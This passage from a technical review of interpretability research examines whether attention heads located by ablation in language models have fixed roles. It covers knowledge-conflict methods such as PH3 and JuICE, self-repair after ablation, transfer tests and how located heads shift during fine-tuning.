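A more direct test would switch off the heads blamed for over-attention and measure how well the model obeys system prompts, including those that conflict with the user's request. The copying test in the counting study comes closest, but copying a few words is much easier than following a rule throughout a reply.

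## Whether a located head has a fixed role

A head's weights are fixed, but its effect depends on the text it receives. Some heads support the prompt's answer in one kind of prompt and work against it in another. A developer who finds a head using one kind of prompt therefore can't assume that suppressing it will help with others. Names such as "driving head" and "retrieval head" can be misleading because they suggest that a head does the same job in every prompt.

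### Context heads and memory heads

The idea of fixed roles is clearest in work on knowledge conflicts, where the prompt contradicts something the model has learned. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" It included only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false sentence. The model is relying on the prompt if it answers "Rome" and on its memory if it answers "Paris."

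The PH3 paper reports two groups of heads with opposite effects in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, mostly in the middle and late layers. Context heads bring the prompt's answer to the last token, and memory heads bring the learned one. PH3 strengthens one source by removing heads that favour the other. To strengthen the prompt's answer, it scores each head by path patching. For a prompt that gives "Rome" where the model learned "Paris", it runs a second prompt with a placeholder token in place of "Rome". It then substitutes each head's output from the second run into the first, holding the other heads fixed, and scores the head by how much this lowers P(Rome) − P(Paris). Finally, it zeroes the few percent of heads with the lowest scores.

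Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, PH3 raised the average share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. A matching procedure raised the share of memory-based answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Instructions were much less reliable. Telling Llama-2-7B to answer from memory lowered its share of memory-based answers from 46.3% to 36.0%, while PH3 raised it to 98.1%.

Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only questions about capitals, then tested them on official languages, countries and continents. On continents, the share of answers from memory rose from 30.9% to 90.5% in Llama-2-7B, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% in GPT-2 XL. PH3 also worked when GPT-3.5 had rewritten the false sentence as a longer document, and it improved recall on general questions with retrieved passages by an average of 6.2%. Jin and colleagues concluded that they had found universal context and memory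 heads, but warned that the heads might have other functions. They did not test how pruning affects general ability.

The same division has since appeared in research on vision-language models. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* selects 20 heads in LLaVA-NeXT that favour the model's stored knowledge and 20 that favour the image.

### Heads that reverse their role

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, argue that a head's role depends on how the prompt presents the false claim. They compared prompts that state the claim in a single sentence with prompts that support it with a paragraph of plausible detail. When given the paragraph, the models almost never gave the answer they had learned in training.

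Heads in Gemma-2b were removed one at a time on questions about capitals, then ranked by how much their removal helped the prompt's answer when there was only one false sentence. The table shows how removing each of the top four changed the probabilities.

| Head removed | Prompt's answer, sentence | Learned answer, sentence | Prompt's answer, paragraph | Learned answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
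| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

With one false sentence, all four heads worked against the prompt's answer. With the paragraph, L9H3 and L13H5 supported it. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads" because removing them promotes the context's answer. By Jin and colleagues' definition, they would be memory heads.)

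The often repeated claim that half of the top context heads switch roles is based on two heads out of four, in one small model, on one type of question. General disturbance to the model may also explain part of the result. When the prompt included the paragraph, zeroing almost any layer's attention or MLP made the learned answer more likely. We would expect this if the model starts out nearly certain of the wrong answer and any damage makes it less certain. A comparison with random heads would show whether L9H3 and L13H5 stand out.

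Li and colleagues also explain how a head could reverse without any change to its weights. They construct a two-layer model whose second-layer head has learned both to copy a word from the prompt, as an induction head does, and to recall a fact about the subject. The model gives the learned answer when:

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it promotes the answer from each. Copying depends on a previous-token head in the first layer. If we remove that head, the second head has nothing to match, so it stops copying and recalls the fact instead. The construction proves that one head can both copy and recall facts, but not that Gemma's heads work this way.

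It also suggests why removing more heads can help less. With the paragraph, the learned answer in Gemma-2b had a probability of 0.03. Removing the single most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Once the first few heads are removed, others on the list may begin to support the learned answer, so removing them too would lower its probability.

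### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice". It first scales each head's output up or down on a small set of examples covering several kinds of conflict, and keeps only the heads whose effect is not harmful for any kind. The model then runs once without changes while JuICE saves these heads' outputs. In a second run, JuICE adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, or subtracts them if the heads favour the unwanted source. Unlike zeroing a head, which removes its entire output, subtracting the saved output cancels what the head did in the first run but keeps anything new it contributes in the second.

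The table shows how often two models gave the correct, learned answer, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Model and method | No conflict | One false sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, unmodified | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2b, PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-2b, JuICE with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2b, JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, unmodified | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
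| Llama-2-7B, PH3 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, JuICE with one run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

In Llama-2, PH3 did as well as JuICE on single false sentences, the kind of conflict PH3 was designed for, but much worse on paragraphs. A fixed role may therefore be a good approximation within one kind of prompt. In Gemma, PH3 lowered accuracy by 17 points on prompts with no conflict. JuICE's second run accounts for 16 to 21 points of its accuracy on conflicting prompts in Gemma. Some of its remaining advantage over PH3 may come from choosing heads on more varied prompts, which also helped in the search for shared entrainment heads.

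JuICE can also be set to favour the prompt. Across five benchmarks where the prompt is right, it raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for PH3. But someone has to choose in advance whether to favour the prompt or the model's memory, and favouring memory makes the model reject true corrections along with false claims.

Later work confirms that small changes to a prompt can greatly affect which source a model uses. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models and found that the wording of the question alone could change the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points (the abstract gives 80). A coherent supporting paragraph made every model more likely to give the prompt's answer. These results show that a search based on one template could cover only a narrow range of a model's behavior, but they don't show that any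 head reversed its role, because the study measured answers rather than heads.

### Heads with several jobs

Attention patterns also suggest that most heads do more than one thing. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads into a dozen operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. The median head's most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention, excluding attention to sinks. Because this measures only attention, it can't show which operations affect the answer.

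Retrieval heads are also less fixed than their name implies. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the heads doing the retrieval change from one generated token to the next and often differ from the 20 highest-scoring heads on a fixed list. A fixed list may therefore include heads that are inactive at a given step and miss others that are active.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, points out that ablating a head that has several roles can show that the head matters without showing what it does.

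### Four kinds of evidence for a role

Researchers often assign a role to a head after finding that removing it does damage, its output contains the relevant information, and restoring that output repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) adds a fourth test of whether the head's output can carry the supposed function into a different prompt.

| Evidence | Test | What a pass shows |
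|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the head | The model needs it for this behaviour |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier on its output | The information is there, whether or not the model uses it |
| Ablation reversal | Remove the head, then restore its own output at some tokens | Where in the text the model needs it |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Insert its output into a prompt that asks for something else | The output carries the function itself |

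Quirke applied these tests to heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The first three tests gave strong results for the time questions in Qwen. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to these questions by 1.875 nats, which reduces its probability to about 15% of its former value. It lowered the log-probability by at most 0.486 nats for the other kinds of question. Classifiers could usually tell from the selected heads' outputs which kind of question the model was answering. For the leading head, L0H0, restoring its normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%.

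This evidence suggests that L0H0 may tell the model whether to add or subtract. To test that, Quirke took the head's output from a question about the time some hours after a given time and inserted it into a matched question about the time some hours before. The log-probability of the first question's answer rose by 1.209. On its own, this increase would suggest that the head's output had transferred addition.

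In a control, Quirke inserted the head's output from another question that required the same operation as the target, and the log-probability of that question's answer rose by 1.338. This effect was slightly larger than when the operations differed, even though there was no change of operation to transfer. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including some that were impossible. L0H0 therefore seems to carry a broad mixture of information about its prompt, rather than an instruction to add.

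In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed the restoration test at the prompt's tokens, but none of them passed the transfer test. In Mistral, restoring L25H12 repaired all the damage on date questions, but moving its output to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by just 0.001.

These failures don't prove that the heads carry no portable function. Quirke checked the general approach by adding a known task vector to Qwen's running total. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The head tests all required overriding an explicit request, and no positive control showed that they could detect a portable function under that condition. Quirke also ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

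The result matters for claims about what a head carries in over-attention, such as the claim that one head transmits the false number in "Describe the four waterlilies". A comparable test would insert that head's output from this prompt into a prompt about a picture of three dogs. If the head carries the number, the model should describe four dogs more often than when the output comes from "Describe the three waterlilies". Chen, Ying and colleagues ran a similar test when they moved opinion heads' outputs between unrelated questions.

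Quirke's tests do not address whether switching off the heads reduces errors. When Rudman and colleagues switched off heads found using false counts, false colours also became less common. That result holds even if nobody knows what information the heads carry. A developer who wants fewer errors needs evidence that switching off the heads helps on new prompts, while the transfer test is meant for explaining the error.

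### Self-repair

Removing a head is also hard to interpret because later layers often respond to the changed input in ways that partly restore the answer, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model by replacing the output of one attention layer at a time. A later attention layer typically contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs suppressed it less. For middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

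Self-repair is also why removing GPT-2 small's three main name movers does so little damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing these three heads together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. To find the backups, they ranked heads by how much more damage removing each one did once the main three were gone. This ranking placed a backup above a random non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

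Single heads show self-repair on ordinary text as well. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as:

self-repair = (change in the right word's logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution to it)

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head.

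A low ablation score is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant. A high score is better evidence that the model needs the head, but it also reflects how poorly other components replace it, so two heads that contribute equally can get very different scores. Rushing and Nanda point out that the most important heads usually matter so much more than the rest that they stay at the top of the ranking despite partial repair. Repair could still change which heads near the cut-off are selected.

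Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without a head that had directly supported the right word. This is a particular problem for research on over-attention, which looks for heads whose removal improves the answer. Switching off a head that had supported the right word would still help on those prompts, but researchers would be wrong to conclude that it had been promoting the error.

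Part of self-repair is a by-product of scaling. Before turning the running total into word scores, the model divides it by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so this division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the amplification restores roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Zero ablation can have an especially large effect on the total's size, so they recommend avoiding it or holding the scaling fixed.

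### Backups or counterweights

Self-repair can happen without a backup switching on. Suppose a head adds 1 to an answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though nothing has taken over the head's role.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the usual explanation. They changed an important component's signal gradually and measured the contribution E of later components:

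E(λ) = b + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which always opposes the signal. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal drops below some level, whereas a counterweight should follow a straight line. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components had a clear slope, and lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at values in between well. Most of these components were not heads, but in GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten testable heads also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

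Ordinary ablations have unpredictable effects on the same scale. Suppose a component's value is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. On a true statement, setting the value to 4 removes the signal (λ = 0), and setting it to 3 reverses the signal (λ = −1). Setting the value to zero gives λ = −4, far beyond a reversal. Mean ablation would give λ = 0 only if the average value were 4.

Both accounts may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL and found self-repair of 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress copying contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and the remaining heads and MLPs contributed 0.51. The larger share could come from backups or from other components that were responding in proportion all along.

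### Located heads after further training

A list of heads can also go out of date when a developer trains the model further. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on one task while trying to preserve performance on another. During training, they repeatedly searched for the components that the task depended on, and they measured how far these had shifted:

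D = Σ |I_after − I_before|

Here I is the causal effect of one connection between components, and the sum covers all connections. Connections involving attention shifted more than those involving MLPs, even on a task that the model already did well before training. Some of this difference may be noise, because the searches were less consistent for attention. In two tests where the researchers trained Mistral-7B or a similar model to forget something, searches on different samples of the same data gave rankings that correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 for attention and 0.88 to 0.96 for MLPs.

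They then trained only the 800 weight matrices that their search had selected beforehand. On arithmetic in Mistral-7B, this worked better than training the whole model but no better than training 800 random matrices. Matrices selected after an ordinary round of fine-tuning did better, which suggests that the earlier search had missed parts the model would later need. The experiment tests whether locating components helps in choosing what to train, but not whether switching off a located head still works after training.

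Many over-attention heads survive ordinary tuning, including the cue heads that base models share with their assistant versions. Located heads can also be good training targets, as LLaVA's hallucination heads were. But there the loss directly penalised the heads' attention to text, whereas in the arithmetic experiment the search only determined which weights could change.

After substantial fine-tuning, a developer can test the previously located heads on new prompts by comparing the effect of switching them off with the effect of switching off a matched random set. If switching off the located heads no longer reduces the model's over-reliance on context more than switching off the random ones, the developer needs to repeat the search.
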